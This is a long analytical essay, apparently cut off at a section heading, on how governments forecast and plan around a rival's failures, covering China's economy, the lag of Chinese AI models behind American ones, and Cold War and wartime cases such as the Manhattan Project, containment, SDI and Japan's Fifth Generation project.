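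Planners tend to extrapolate from current trends. In 1961, a popular textbook by the economist Paul Samuelson gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s, and in the late 1980s many people expected Japan to keep outgrowing everyone else.

Extrapolating past growth works for countries that already grow at a normal pace. Pritchett and Summers show that someone who knew Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth rate of 1.9 percent a year could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1 percent. An American plan that assumes ordinary American growth is therefore fairly safe. A plan that assumes AI will soon lift American growth far above its long-run rate needs a specific argument, as does a Chinese plan that assumes growth well above the world average.

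### Predictions of China's decline

In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer and commentator Gordon Chang predicted that the People's Republic would fall within five years, perhaps ten. When the ten years were nearly up, he wrote in the magazine *Foreign Policy* that he had been wrong by a year and that the Communist Party would fall in 2012. The party is still in power, so both predictions failed.

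The best-known optimistic forecast from that period came from *The Economist*, which predicted in December 2011 that China's economy would overtake America's in dollar terms in 2018. That year, China's economy was about two thirds as large. The economist Michael Pettis rightly doubted that forecast, but he also expected China's growth to average no more than 3 to 4 percent a year during Xi Jinping's first decade in power. The official figure was around 6 percent.

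Pritchett and Summers came closer. They based their main forecast on the average behaviour of other countries, not on a theory of Chinese politics, and predicted that China would grow 5.0 percent a year per person from 2013 to 2023. Extrapolating the previous decade would have given 9.7 percent. By official statistics the result was about 5.6 percent. Economists dispute those statistics, and if true growth was lower, the forecast was closer still. But the International Monetary Fund forecast 6.5 percent a year for 2014 to 2018, more than Pritchett and Summers thought likely, and on official figures it was almost exactly right. Critics of their paper had argued that a country still far behind the technological frontier can grow unusually fast for a long time by adopting what others have invented, and that argument seems to have had some merit.

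Growth of 5.6 percent a year still makes people about 70 percent richer in ten years. The forecast that Chinese growth would nearly halve was good, but a planner who heard it in 2013 and concluded that China was failing would have been wrong.

Many other predictions cannot be scored because they have no date. In 2015 the political scientist David Shambaugh wrote that the endgame of Chinese Communist rule had begun, a claim that could stay unresolved for decades. Strategists disagree about claims made since 2021 that Chinese power has peaked, and whether those claims hold depends on the measure as well as the date. In dollars, China's economy shrank from about three quarters of the size of America's in 2021 to about two thirds in 2023. Adjusted for prices in each country, it was already larger than America's and continued to grow.

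These forecasts are few and unrepresentative, since people remember bold predictions. Forecasts of a slowdown have been much more accurate than forecasts of a collapse, but a plan that relies on a rival's failure usually requires something closer to a collapse.

### How far behind China is in AI

Public claims about China's lag in AI have changed much faster than claims about its economy. In March 2023 Robin Li, the head of the Chinese search company Baidu, said its new chatbot was about two months behind ChatGPT, and another Chinese founder publicly mocked him for it. In the spring of 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, thought China was possibly two years behind. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said two or three years. By November Schmidt was saying China had caught up. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, put the lag at three to six months.

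The usual way to check such claims is to measure how long ago a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, and most leading closed ones are American. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the company Artificial Analysis's widely used index and finds a maximum lag of 9.8 months, for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. By mid-2026 the lag had shrunk to between two and three and a half months. Li was almost certainly too optimistic about his own company, and Schmidt's figure of two or three years was more than double the largest lag on this measure. Sacks was about right. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of around three months for October 2025.

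Extrapolating the trend in the measured lag can also mislead forecasters. Dborin's undated post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open-weight model would catch up with the frontier on that day. Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was still about three months behind.

Raschka's figure also differs from Epoch AI's October 2026 finding that open-weight models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity, but both can be right because they measure different skills. Raschka used the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many kinds of task, while Epoch AI used an index of cyber tasks alone. A model's results on the two can be far apart. For example, Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in July 2026. But British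 and American government institutes found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Even within cybersecurity, the measured lag between Chinese and American AI models depends on the task. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in mid-2026. The model was four months behind on short, narrow tasks, where it matched an American model from February, and seven months behind on long simulated attacks, where it matched one from the previous November.

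Developers can also tune their models for benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, similarly found Kimi K3 more brittle than its excellent scores suggested. Many well-known benchmarks are public, so general indexes may understate the follower's lag.

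Estimates of the lag vary even for a single model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* finds that DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, while yaroslavvb's method puts V3 almost ten months behind. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, around the time the gap was smallest according to the 17-benchmark comparison. A single measurement that winter could have shown nearly the largest lag on record or nearly the smallest.

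A lag in months also doesn't show how far apart the models' scores are. If closed models reached a score of 50 in September and an open-weight model reaches it in December, the lag is three months whether the best closed model now scores 52 or 70. Epoch AI therefore reports the difference in points as well. In the first part of 2026, the lag averaged four months and the difference averaged 8 points on Epoch's general index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

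A plan that requires a six-month American lead looks sound by Epoch AI's cyber figure but has already failed by Raschka's. None of these measurements includes unreleased models, so the true American lead could be longer, or shorter if a Chinese company has a strong unreleased model.

### What these errors do to a plan

In the earlier chip example, the bet on the rival's failure beat the robust plan if the rival was more likely than not to fail. If officials put that chance at 90 percent, the bet seems to be worth 9 and the robust plan 5.8. But if events that officials call 90 percent likely happen only 57 percent of the time, as in Friedman's survey, the bet is worth 5.7 and the robust plan 5.1, so the bet's advantage shrinks from 3.2 to 0.6.

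The bet is much harder to justify when it also depends on the state's own growth. If that growth has a 70 percent chance of happening, the rival's chance of failure must exceed 80 percent. The officials Friedman studied were right less than 75 percent of the time even when they claimed to be certain. If forecasts of a rival's failure are no more accurate than that, even an official's certainty would not justify the bet.

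The 70 percent chance of growth is also a forecast, and Frankel's results suggest that governments tend to set it too high. If the true chance is below 60 percent, the robust plan is better even when the rival is certain to fail. Officials who think the rival's failure and their own growth are each 90 percent likely will expect a plan that needs both to succeed about four times in five. If each happens only 57 percent of the time and the two are independent, that plan will succeed about one time in three.

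Better forecasters would change these results. In the Good Judgment Project, a large study in which members of the public forecast world events, outcomes that participants called 95 percent likely happened about 85 percent of the time. At 85 percent, the bet that also needs growth is worth 5.95 against 5.7, so it is narrowly the better choice. Underconfident analysts, like the Canadians, might say 75 percent when the truth was 85, leading their government to turn down a bet it should have taken. A government can't tell which kind of analysts it has without scoring their forecasts, and most governments don't do this systematically, although Friedman's procedure took only about twenty minutes per cohort.

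## Histories of planning against Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan

Few governments check the accuracy of their forecasts, but in several well-documented cases planners recorded what they expected of a rival, and later evidence showed what the rival had done. American planners assumed that Germany could build an atomic bomb and that Japan could build computers that reasoned, but neither country did. They also spent more than forty years trying to outlast the Soviet Union, hoping its weaknesses would grow.

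### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier, and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942, therefore treated Germany as a competent rival with a head start.

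The project's leaders were less confident about American engineering. Nobody knew which method would produce enough material for a bomb, so General Leslie Groves, the project's director, built plants to enrich uranium in several ways and reactors to make plutonium, all at the same time. By the end of 1945 this had cost about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the United States spent on the war.

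The German army had studied the same physics and decided early in 1942 that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. It handed most of the research to a civilian council. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, offered support that June, the physicists asked for little. In all, Germany spent about a thousandth as much on nuclear work as the United States did.

Germany's limited effort to build an atomic bomb is hard to call a strategic mistake. The Americans had far more money and nobody was bombing their factories, yet they tested their first bomb ten weeks after Germany had surrendered. If Germany had tried as hard, it would probably have lost the war with an unfinished bomb and fewer tanks. Its scientists did make errors. A faulty measurement in 1941 led them to underrate graphite as a reactor material, so they depended on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant that the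 Allies kept attacking. Historians disagree about how much the measurement mattered. The scientists also seem to have given little thought to rival bomb programs. Several of them were interned in England in August 1945, and at first they refused to believe the news from Hiroshima.

The Americans were slow to check their assumption about Germany. They waited until late 1943 to set up the Alsos mission, which followed the Allied armies in search of German nuclear research. In November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg and found the papers of a leading German physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one.

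The work continued even though the Germans had given up on building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project when he learned this, but hardly anyone followed him. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had already agreed that September that they might use the bomb against Japan. The plants were mostly built, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union.

The original decision to build the bomb was sound given what the Americans knew, because a German monopoly would have been catastrophic and the project cost little compared with the rest of the war. After documents captured at Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that Germany was not close to a bomb, the project needed a different justification, and there is little sign that anyone in authority asked whether it had one. When a plan assumes that a rival is competent, it can easily continue after the rival has dropped out. The American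 project also gave the Soviet Union a reason to speed up its own work on a bomb.

### Containment

In 1947 George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, proposed a policy of *containment*, meaning firm and patient resistance wherever the Soviet Union tried to expand. He expected the Soviet Union to weaken if the West held it back for long enough, and pointed to its exhausted population, its lopsided economy and a party with no settled way of passing power from one leader to the next.

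Kennan's plan also depended on the West. In a telegram from Moscow the year before, he had written that much would depend on the health and vigour of American society, because communism fed on "diseased tissue". He treated that health as something Americans still had to work on, which is a more careful assumption than Pericles made about Athens. The plan also required only fairly ordinary economic growth, which is among the safer things to forecast in a rich country.

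Krepinevich and Watts (2009), in *Regaining Strategic Competence*, credit Kennan with seeing that the Soviet regime carried "the seeds of its own decay". He had called this only a strong possibility, and had wondered what ten to fifteen years of containment might do to Russia. The Soviet Union did collapse, but forty-four years later.

A forecast that was wrong by three decades did not ruin containment. If the Soviet economy had thrived, the policy would still have kept Western Europe and Japan out of Soviet hands, so the United States was preparing for Soviet errors but did not need them to come by any particular date. Andrew May, an official in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, told Manea (2014) in *The Art of Tailoring Competitive Strategies* that American strategy since the 1950s had rested on the idea that "if we could just not lose, we could eventually win".

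But the extra decades brought heavy spending and many deaths. The United States spent between about 5 and 10 percent of its national income on defence in most years of the Cold War, and more than 90,000 Americans died in Korea and Vietnam. Kennan himself opposed the war in Vietnam and complained that Washington had turned a mainly political idea into a military one. The basic choice looks sound given what he knew in 1947, but that doesn't justify every war fought in its name.

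### How analysts looked for costly habits

In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that once each side could destroy the other, further missiles were a waste of money. He capped American forces at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones, and expected Soviet leaders to reason roughly as he did and show similar restraint. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) gives the Soviet totals by 1975 as 1,572 land-based and 815 submarine-launched missiles. Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official, later attributed the build-up to rivalry within the Soviet defence industry.

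McNamara assumed that the Soviet Union was a sensible rival and that a sensible rival would want what he wanted. The second assumption led him to expect restraint from a state that was trying to get ahead. Archidamus's advice to prepare as if the enemy's plans were good doesn't require that assumption.

Joseph Loftus and Andrew Marshall, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, examined long-term trends in Soviet military spending. Their RAND colleague James Schlesinger built on their findings. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on defences against aircraft and on nuclear weapons that could reach only as far as Europe. For years it did remarkably little to acquire weapons that could reach the United States.

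They explained this by Soviet history and organisation. Germany had invaded in 1941 and bombed Moscow, so Soviet leaders worried most about another attack from the west. Air defence was a separate service with enough standing to protect its own budget. The army controlled the first strategic missiles and had little interest in targets on other continents. Schlesinger added that shorter-range weapons were easier for a poorer country to build, and complained that American analysts tended to overlook the limits on Soviet resources.

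Marshall set out the general method in a 1972 report that remained secret until 2010. RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), the German translation, argues in its foreword that the United States was in a prolonged arms competition and should assess its nature, clarify American aims and so become a strong competitor. Balzer quotes Marshall's central recommendation, to look for areas of American comparative advantage and steer the competition into them. Since both sides had limited money, the United States should try to spend less on reaching its goals than the Soviet Union spent on reaching its own.

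Marshall ran the Office of Net Assessment from 1973. *Net assessment* is the long-term comparison of two sides' forces, spending and ways of making decisions. Planners applied it in *competitive strategies*, which match a lasting strength of their own side against a lasting weakness of the rival.

May described to Manea how an analyst might find such a weakness. The analyst first looks for anomalies in the rival's existing behavior, especially spending that makes no obvious sense. He then asks what in the rival's history, institutions or leadership explains them, and whether those causes are likely to last. May preferred this to starting from scratch and inventing a fear for the rival.

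Andre's *Competitive Strategies* describes the next stage, in which planners worked through at least three moves: an American action, the probable Soviet response and an American reply. They looked fifteen or twenty years ahead, because a weakness that the rival could repair within a year was of little use. Andre writes that the ideal competitor is reasonably predictable, but adds that the Soviet Union often surprised Western intelligence.

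Some officials resisted the approach because they thought a centralised dictatorship would notice an expensive mistake and correct it at once. May called this "completely misguided". The Soviet state consisted of several very large organisations, and large organisations follow routines.

By the mid-1970s American planners were more likely to underrate their own side. The United States was leaving Vietnam, and the Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear arms. Schlesinger, who became defence secretary in 1973, told Congress that the Soviets were not "ten feet tall". His optimism was unusual, and it rested partly on his argument, made since 1960, that Americans greatly underestimated how much military spending burdened the Soviet economy.

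### Bombers and Soviet air defence

The best-known competitive strategy used American bombers to encourage Soviet spending on air defence. Balzer reports that air defence took 15 percent of the Soviet military budget in the 1960s, while the United States was cutting back its own. McNamara called the Soviet effort "the greatest single military error in the world". By then, ballistic missiles could reach Soviet cities despite the air defences.

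A Soviet leader might have disagreed, because his goals included the survival of the regime, and American bombers threatened it even if missiles threatened it more. McNamara was judging the spending by American standards, though the money was probably badly spent by Soviet standards too.

Schlesinger wanted the Soviets to spend more on air defence. In December 1974 he told President Gerald Ford that the B-1, a bomber designed to fly low under radar, would "force large air defense expenditures", using money that might otherwise go to more worrying Soviet weapons. He made the same case for cruise missiles, which fly low and steer by comparing the ground beneath them with a stored map. President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, partly because cruise missiles looked cheaper, and Ronald Reagan revived it four years later. Balzer reports that Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose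 by 8 percent in the mid-1980s, when the Soviet economy badly needed the money.

CSBA, an American defence research institute, has promoted the view that the B-1 bomber imposed disproportionate costs on the Soviet military. Kenneth Ekman, an air force colonel, tried to check the accounts in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (2014) and found them incomplete. The Pentagon had put Soviet spending on surface-to-air missiles at $120 billion. Ekman calculated that the United States had paid about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, just to buy its bombers and tanker aircraft.

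The Soviet total excludes radars, anti-aircraft guns and at least fifteen types of aircraft, while the American total excludes upgrades, crews, bases and fuel. Each dollar of military spending was also a greater burden on the Soviet Union, because its economy was not much more than half the size of America's by the CIA's estimates. The American bombers did more than frighten Soviet planners, so only part of their cost should be assigned to that purpose. The Soviet Union may well have come off worse, but the published figures don't show by how much.

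They also don't show how much of the Soviet spending the bombers caused. Ekman notes that the Soviet air defence service was powerful enough that it might have received the money whatever the Americans did. Suppose the service would have spent 100 units anyway, and the new American weapons raised this by the 8 percent that Balzer reports, to 108. The weapons would then have caused only about 7 percent of the total, or more if the budget would otherwise have fallen. This is a problem for the whole method, because the more firmly a rival holds to a costly habit, the easier the habit is to predict and the less of it a planner can claim to have caused.

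One great merit of the bomber strategy was that it didn't depend on a Soviet mistake. Moscow could either build more defences, leaving less money for missiles and tanks, or let American bombers reach their targets more easily. Not every weapon that officials defend in this way has that merit. Ekman recalls a Pentagon budget review in which a colleague supported the clearly weaker of two fighter programmes because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman had no answer and gave way. Officials can defend almost any project with this argument unless someone asks what the project is worth if the rival ignores it.

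The method was also dangerous. Schlesinger wanted to threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, including their hold on power, and he expected their fear to affect their budgets. But leaders who fear a surprise attack may also mistake an exercise or a radar fault for one. The $120 billion and $128 billion figures do not measure that risk, which both countries bore.

In 1986 Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, made competitive strategies an official Pentagon programme, with a council, task forces and war games. It achieved little. Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, reports that the programme had practically stopped working by January 1989 and, in a passage Ekman quotes, that the secretary never used it to make a decision directly about the long-term competition. Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, said the aim was to get the most from American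 money and to steer Soviet spending away from the most threatening forces, and denied that it was to bankrupt the Soviet Union. Marshall's way of thinking seems to have had more influence in the 1970s, when a few officials simply used it.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme to find ways of shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles, partly from space. It cost about $30 billion over its first ten years and never produced the shield Reagan had described. Many Americans nevertheless believe that SDI won the Cold War by leading the Soviet Union to ruin itself trying to keep up.

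Careful writers make more limited claims about how the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) affected the Soviet Union. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, suggests that SDI set off a debate among Soviet leaders, that supporters of competing in space weapons won the debate at first, and that their failure to produce such weapons taught the leadership it could not compete. Krepinevich and Watts count SDI among the causes of the Soviet collapse but think economic decline and lost faith in the system mattered more. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that SDI played some part in the collapse, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

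For a long time nobody could test these claims properly. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* points out that the literature on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* used Soviet ones, mainly the papers of the same Vitalii Kataev who blamed the missile build-up on the defence industry. Kataev had advised the Communist Party's secretary for that industry and kept his own notes and copies of official documents.

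At first the Soviet government did little. A commission of scientists and officials concluded that even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry was more enthusiastic because it saw a chance to advance its own projects.

In July 1985 the Soviet defence industry won approval for two large programmes, one for ground-based missile defence and one for space weapons. They were nominally comparable in scale to the American Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but most of their projects were older than SDI, and some had begun in the 1970s. The space programme included the Mir space station and nearly every satellite the country was building. Grouping these projects together probably made it easier to get funding. The government did not commit to deploying anything, and most of the new projects never got beyond paper studies.

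Skif was a Soviet spacecraft meant eventually to carry a laser for attacking satellites. The industry hurried to launch a mock-up in May 1987. By then the leadership worried that testing weapons in space would damage arms talks with Washington, and officials had already cancelled most of the experiments on board for that reason. A software error kept the craft from reaching orbit, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

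Meanwhile, Soviet engineers had found cheaper ways to counter SDI. In the summer of 1987 the government approved two programmes of countermeasures, including missiles that would spend less time in their vulnerable launch phase, missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot, better decoys, and rockets to destroy American satellites. Most of these measures used proven technology. The government held the missile measures in reserve in case arms talks failed or the Americans built a shield. That December it signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles without getting any limits on SDI.

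Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the response to it added substantially to the Soviet economic burden, which is about as strong a case against the bankruptcy claim as documents can provide. Mahnken's claim is harder to test this way, because the papers of a defence-industry adviser are a better guide to programmes than to what Soviet leaders privately feared. Even so, the order of events fits his claim poorly. Soviet leaders gave up on an expensive contest in space weapons, as Mahnken says, but only after they had good reason to think they didn't need one.

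The Soviet Union came close to the costly error of copying SDI but mostly avoided it, helped by technical reviews and by arms talks that gave opponents of the programmes something else to support. A forecast that it would copy SDI would have looked right in July 1985 and wrong two years later. Probably few people in Washington had planned on such an error anyway. Ekman cites a historian sympathetic to competitive strategies who concedes that SDI had no explicit connection with them.

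SDI also encouraged the Soviet Union to develop some weapons that the United States did not want to face. Soviet engineers developed a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to evade defences, and tested it twice in 1990. Russia inherited the warhead and tested it again in 2004. A missile from the same effort entered Russian service in 1997.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier computers had mostly done calculations, but this generation was meant to reason from large stores of facts, using many processors at once and programming based on formal logic. People would eventually be able to talk to the computers in ordinary language.

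American experts had good reason to take this seriously. Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips after an earlier government project, and were doing well in cars and consumer electronics. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a widely read 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing altogether.

The United States responded through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. American computer and chip companies also formed a joint research company in Texas, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to reduce the legal risk of such cooperation. Britain responded with a five-year programme worth about £350 million.

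The Japanese government spent about ¥54 billion, or a little over $400 million. Its researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors and met several technical targets. But the machines could not understand people or reason about everyday matters, and hardly anyone wanted to buy them because ordinary workstations had become faster and much cheaper. In 1992 the ministry gave the software away.

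The American programme also missed its main goals. DARPA had promised a driverless vehicle that could cross open country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage naval battles. The vehicle followed a road at walking pace in 1985 and later improved somewhat, but DARPA stopped funding it before the end of the decade. None of the three became the general machine intelligence DARPA had advertised. The money did help develop parallel computers and speech recognition, which had other uses.

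The United States therefore responded to Japan's plan as if it would succeed, although it later failed. This was reasonable given what the United States knew in 1983. The response cost a hundred million dollars a year, well under a tenth of 1 percent of the defence budget, and Japan's recent record in electronics was excellent. The Americans had good reason to assume that Japan would carry out its plan well, but less reason to assume that the plan's goal was within reach. Japan's engineers were competent, but nobody could have reached that goal by 1992 with those methods, and the Americans had adopted much the same goal.

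The United States lost less by this than it might have because DARPA had funded several kinds of hardware and software. A country that had only copied the Japanese design would have gained little.

DARPA officials were already considering a large computing programme before they used the threat from Japan's project to help persuade Congress. Two years later, the Soviet defence industry used SDI in much the same way. A planner who sees a rival's spending rise after a move of her own should therefore be slow to conclude that she caused the increase, since the rival's agencies may have used the move to justify spending they already wanted.

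### Habits and single blunders

Soviet spending on air defence was a habit that appeared in the budget year after year. Analysts could trace it to a war and to a powerful branch of the armed forces, and anyone who expected it to continue could check that prediction regularly.

Krepinevich and Watts count Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 among the blunders that helped the Allies win, because he attacked without understanding what it might take to defeat Russia. The invasion was a single decision. In the summer of 1940, Britain had good reason to hope for such a blunder but no track record from which to estimate its probability, so a plan that needed it by a certain month would have been reckless. Hitler also made some mistakes repeatedly, such as forbidding armies to retreat when they could no longer hold their ground. After he lost an army that way at Stalingrad, the Allies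 could reasonably expect him to do it again, and he did.

A rival's habits are safer to plan around than its single blunders, but they can end abruptly. Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on long-range offensive forces. An American who assumed in 1964 that this would continue would have had nearly twenty years of evidence, but would have been badly wrong by 1969, when the Soviet Union overtook the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had convinced Soviet leaders that such weapons mattered, and their engineers had learned to build good ones.

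The air defence habit survived the same shock because the service that benefited from it was still powerful and the memory of 1941 hadn't faded. The neglect of long-range missiles, however, was partly due to a technical difficulty that engineers could solve. May's question about whether a cause is likely to last is therefore more useful than another ten years of spending data, although only a very good analyst could have answered it correctly in 1964.

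The two kinds of expectation also call for different plans. If a rival has a habit, a planner can commit a few resources, see whether the rival behaves as predicted and then decide whether to commit more. A planner cannot test the prediction of a single blunder this way, and can usually only keep enough in reserve to take advantage if it happens, as Sparta did when Athens lost its army in Sicily.

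### Which bets get remembered

The literature on competitive strategies concentrates on bombers and SDI because the Soviet Union lost. Ekman complains that histories of cost imposition tend to record successes, give incomplete accounts and credit planners with effects that people noticed only later. He also notes that defence secretaries do not publicise their failures in their annual reports to Congress.

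One standard success story is Britain's 1906 launch of HMS *Dreadnought*, which some historians call a victory of cost imposition, though it was also expensive for Britain. The battleship was so powerful that it made every older one obsolete, and Germany had to redesign its fleet and widen the Kiel Canal. But Britain had the largest fleet of old ships to lose. It retired 150 vessels and paid up to 30 percent more for each new battleship, and at least one assessment concluded that the two countries devoted about equal resources to the race.

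When a plan that relies on a rival's weakness fails, historians often classify it as the planner's own mistake. In 1941 Hitler expected the Soviet Union to fall in a single campaign, and Japan's leaders expected the Americans to accept a settlement after heavy early losses. Both plans relied on the enemy giving way, and both ended in disaster. Historians list them among German and Japanese blunders, so studies of how well it works to count on an enemy's errors seldom include them, although they belong there as much as the B-1 bomber does.

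Selective reporting could make bets on a rival's errors look much more successful than they are. Suppose states make twenty such bets and six pay off, a success rate of 30 percent. If historians of strategy write up five of the six successes but only two of the fourteen failures, readers will see five successes in seven cases and put the rate at 71 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But in the chip programme described earlier, betting on the rival's failure made sense only if that failure was more likely than not, so a reader who believed the 71 percent figure would place a bet that the true rate of 30 percent didn't justify.

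Predictions that planners wrote down beforehand are better evidence than successes identified afterwards. Schlesinger's 1974 memorandum on the B-1 contains one of the few such predictions in this literature. He correctly predicted the direction of Soviet spending but gave no amount or date, so it is hard to judge how good the prediction was.

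## What American and Chinese strategists write about each other's mistakes

Much of the current argument about Chinese weakness is public. Several American writers agree that China is in trouble but draw nearly opposite conclusions about what the United States should do.

### The case for letting China fail by itself

Defense Priorities, a Washington research group that favours military restraint, wants the United States to let China make its own mistakes. It argues that containment gets too much credit for the outcome of the Cold War, because the Soviet Union largely ruined itself. From 1976 Moscow gained friendly governments in Angola, Ethiopia, Nicaragua and elsewhere, and almost all of them soon needed money or help with a civil war. Moscow then invaded Afghanistan. Defense Priorities concludes that the Soviets would have been better off contained. Its other example is Japan, whose growth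 stalled in the early 1990s without Washington causing it.

Defense Priorities expects something similar of China. Chinese lending for foreign infrastructure under the Belt and Road Initiative fell from $75 billion in 2016 to $4 billion in 2019, and bullying diplomacy pushed several of China's neighbours towards the United States. China also has heavy debts, an ageing population and a government that distrusts private business. Defense Priorities therefore argues that Washington should keep trading with China, help Taiwan prepare to defend itself and otherwise wait.

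Only part of this case relies on Chinese mistakes. Defense Priorities also argues that China wants little territory beyond Taiwan and some disputed borders and waters. If so, China would be a limited danger even if it made no mistakes. If it has larger ambitions, the policy works only if China stumbles before it can pursue them. The argument therefore depends more on what China wants than on its many troubles.

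The historical parallels are also weaker than they look. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done without containment, because American troops stayed in Europe throughout. Japan was an ally with American bases on its soil, so its rise raised a different question. The list of troubles can mislead too. It includes a fall in Chinese business start-ups from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, but the number of new firms is a poor guide to how good the best of them will be. DeepSeek began in 2023, and its chatbot alarmed American investors less than two years later.

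### The case that a weakening China is more dangerous

Brands and Beckley (2021), in *China Is a Declining Power*, accept much of the same diagnosis but want the United States to prepare for a major war. They argue that a state should postpone a fight while its position is improving, but that once it has risen fast and expects to fall behind, it has a reason to fight while it still can.

Brands and Beckley's main examples are Germany and Japan. In 1914 Germany had the strongest army in Europe but expected its enemies to outmatch it within two or three years. Japan's annual economic growth fell from 6.1 percent between 1904 and 1919 to 1.8 percent in the 1920s. In 1941 it attacked the United States while it had a temporary military advantage in the Pacific. Brands and Beckley also cite the historian Donald Kagan, who thought Athens became more belligerent before the Peloponnesian War because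 it feared losing its naval advantage.

They think China is reaching the same point. Between 2020 and 2050 it will lose about 200 million working-age adults and gain about 200 million elderly people. By the figures they use, its productivity fell by 1.3 percent a year between 2008 and 2019. Its neighbours are also arming. If they are right, waiting for China to fail is a bad plan, because its failures would bring the danger sooner.

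Defense Priorities replies that an invasion of Taiwan would be extremely difficult because China would have to send thousands of ships across rough water within range of drones. CIA director William Burns said in 2023 that Xi Jinping and his generals doubted they could do it, and the retired ambassador Winston Lord has put the chance of an invasion in the next decade or two at 1 or 2 percent. These are good reasons to think an attack would fail but weaker reasons to think China won't attempt one, since Japan went to war in 1941 even though its leaders knew their chances were poor.

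A more serious problem for Brands and Beckley is their choice of cases. Their list of aggressive "peaking powers" includes France after the 1970s, which sent soldiers to its former African colonies, but these interventions were far smaller than the war of 1914. Japan after 1990 had one of the longest slowdowns of any rich country and attacked nobody, which shows that a slowdown alone is not enough to make a country attack its neighbours. The case hardly refutes the theory, though, because Japan had American protection and a democratic government, and China has neither.

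China has not gone to war in the five years since their article, but this is only mild evidence against their theory. Suppose the theory implied a 10 percent chance of war each year, and their critics expected 1 percent. Five peaceful years would have a 59 percent chance if the theory were right and a 95 percent chance if the critics were, so the peace should shift the odds towards the critics by a factor of only 1.6.

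### Whether China's leaders think they have peaked

A government would rush into war to get ahead of its decline only if it believed it was declining. In *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, writes that he looked for public signs of this belief among China's leaders and found none. In March 2024 Xi told American executives that China had not collapsed as people once predicted and would not peak as people now predicted. The Chinese officials and experts Hass met privately mostly thought the United States was the one in decline.

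Medeiros (2024) adds in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that nobody has defined a peak clearly enough to recognise one. China's economy could slow while its navy and diplomatic influence keep growing, and its leaders might not notice a peak until years later. He also thinks Xi chose part of the slowdown by shrinking an overheated property sector and steering money into advanced manufacturing. In that case, some of what observers in Washington see as failure is economic damage that Xi is willing to accept, although he may have misjudged its extent.

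Medeiros himself gives the best reply to both. He points out that if Xi had doubts, he would probably hide them even from his own party, because they would invite criticism. We would therefore expect Xi's speeches to sound confident whether he was confident or worried. Private conversations are slightly better evidence, but Chinese officials have good reasons to be careful in those too.

Hass and Medeiros want Washington to prepare for a long contest with a China that may keep growing. Hass would put most of the effort into American innovation, the economy and alliances. That plan works even if China makes few mistakes. It is less suited to a sudden attack, and Hass concedes that China's leaders have sometimes reacted more violently to outside challenges when they had trouble at home, as in the 1962 border war with India. But he worries that Americans who expect China to lash out will read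 every stockpile as preparation for war. Some American officers have predicted an invasion of Taiwan in 2023, 2025 or 2027, and none happened in 2023 or 2025.

Hass also thinks it is better for the United States if China's leaders "underperform while remaining overconfident", so Washington shouldn't interrupt their bad decisions. This advice is sensible when China is wasting subsidies. But overconfidence could start a war over Taiwan that would harm both countries, and Hass wants Washington to keep showing resolve there.

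The weaker part of their plan is its reliance on American governments to keep investing and to look after their alliances for decades. Medeiros calls a failure to sustain that support the biggest risk.

### Counting Chinese phrases about American decline

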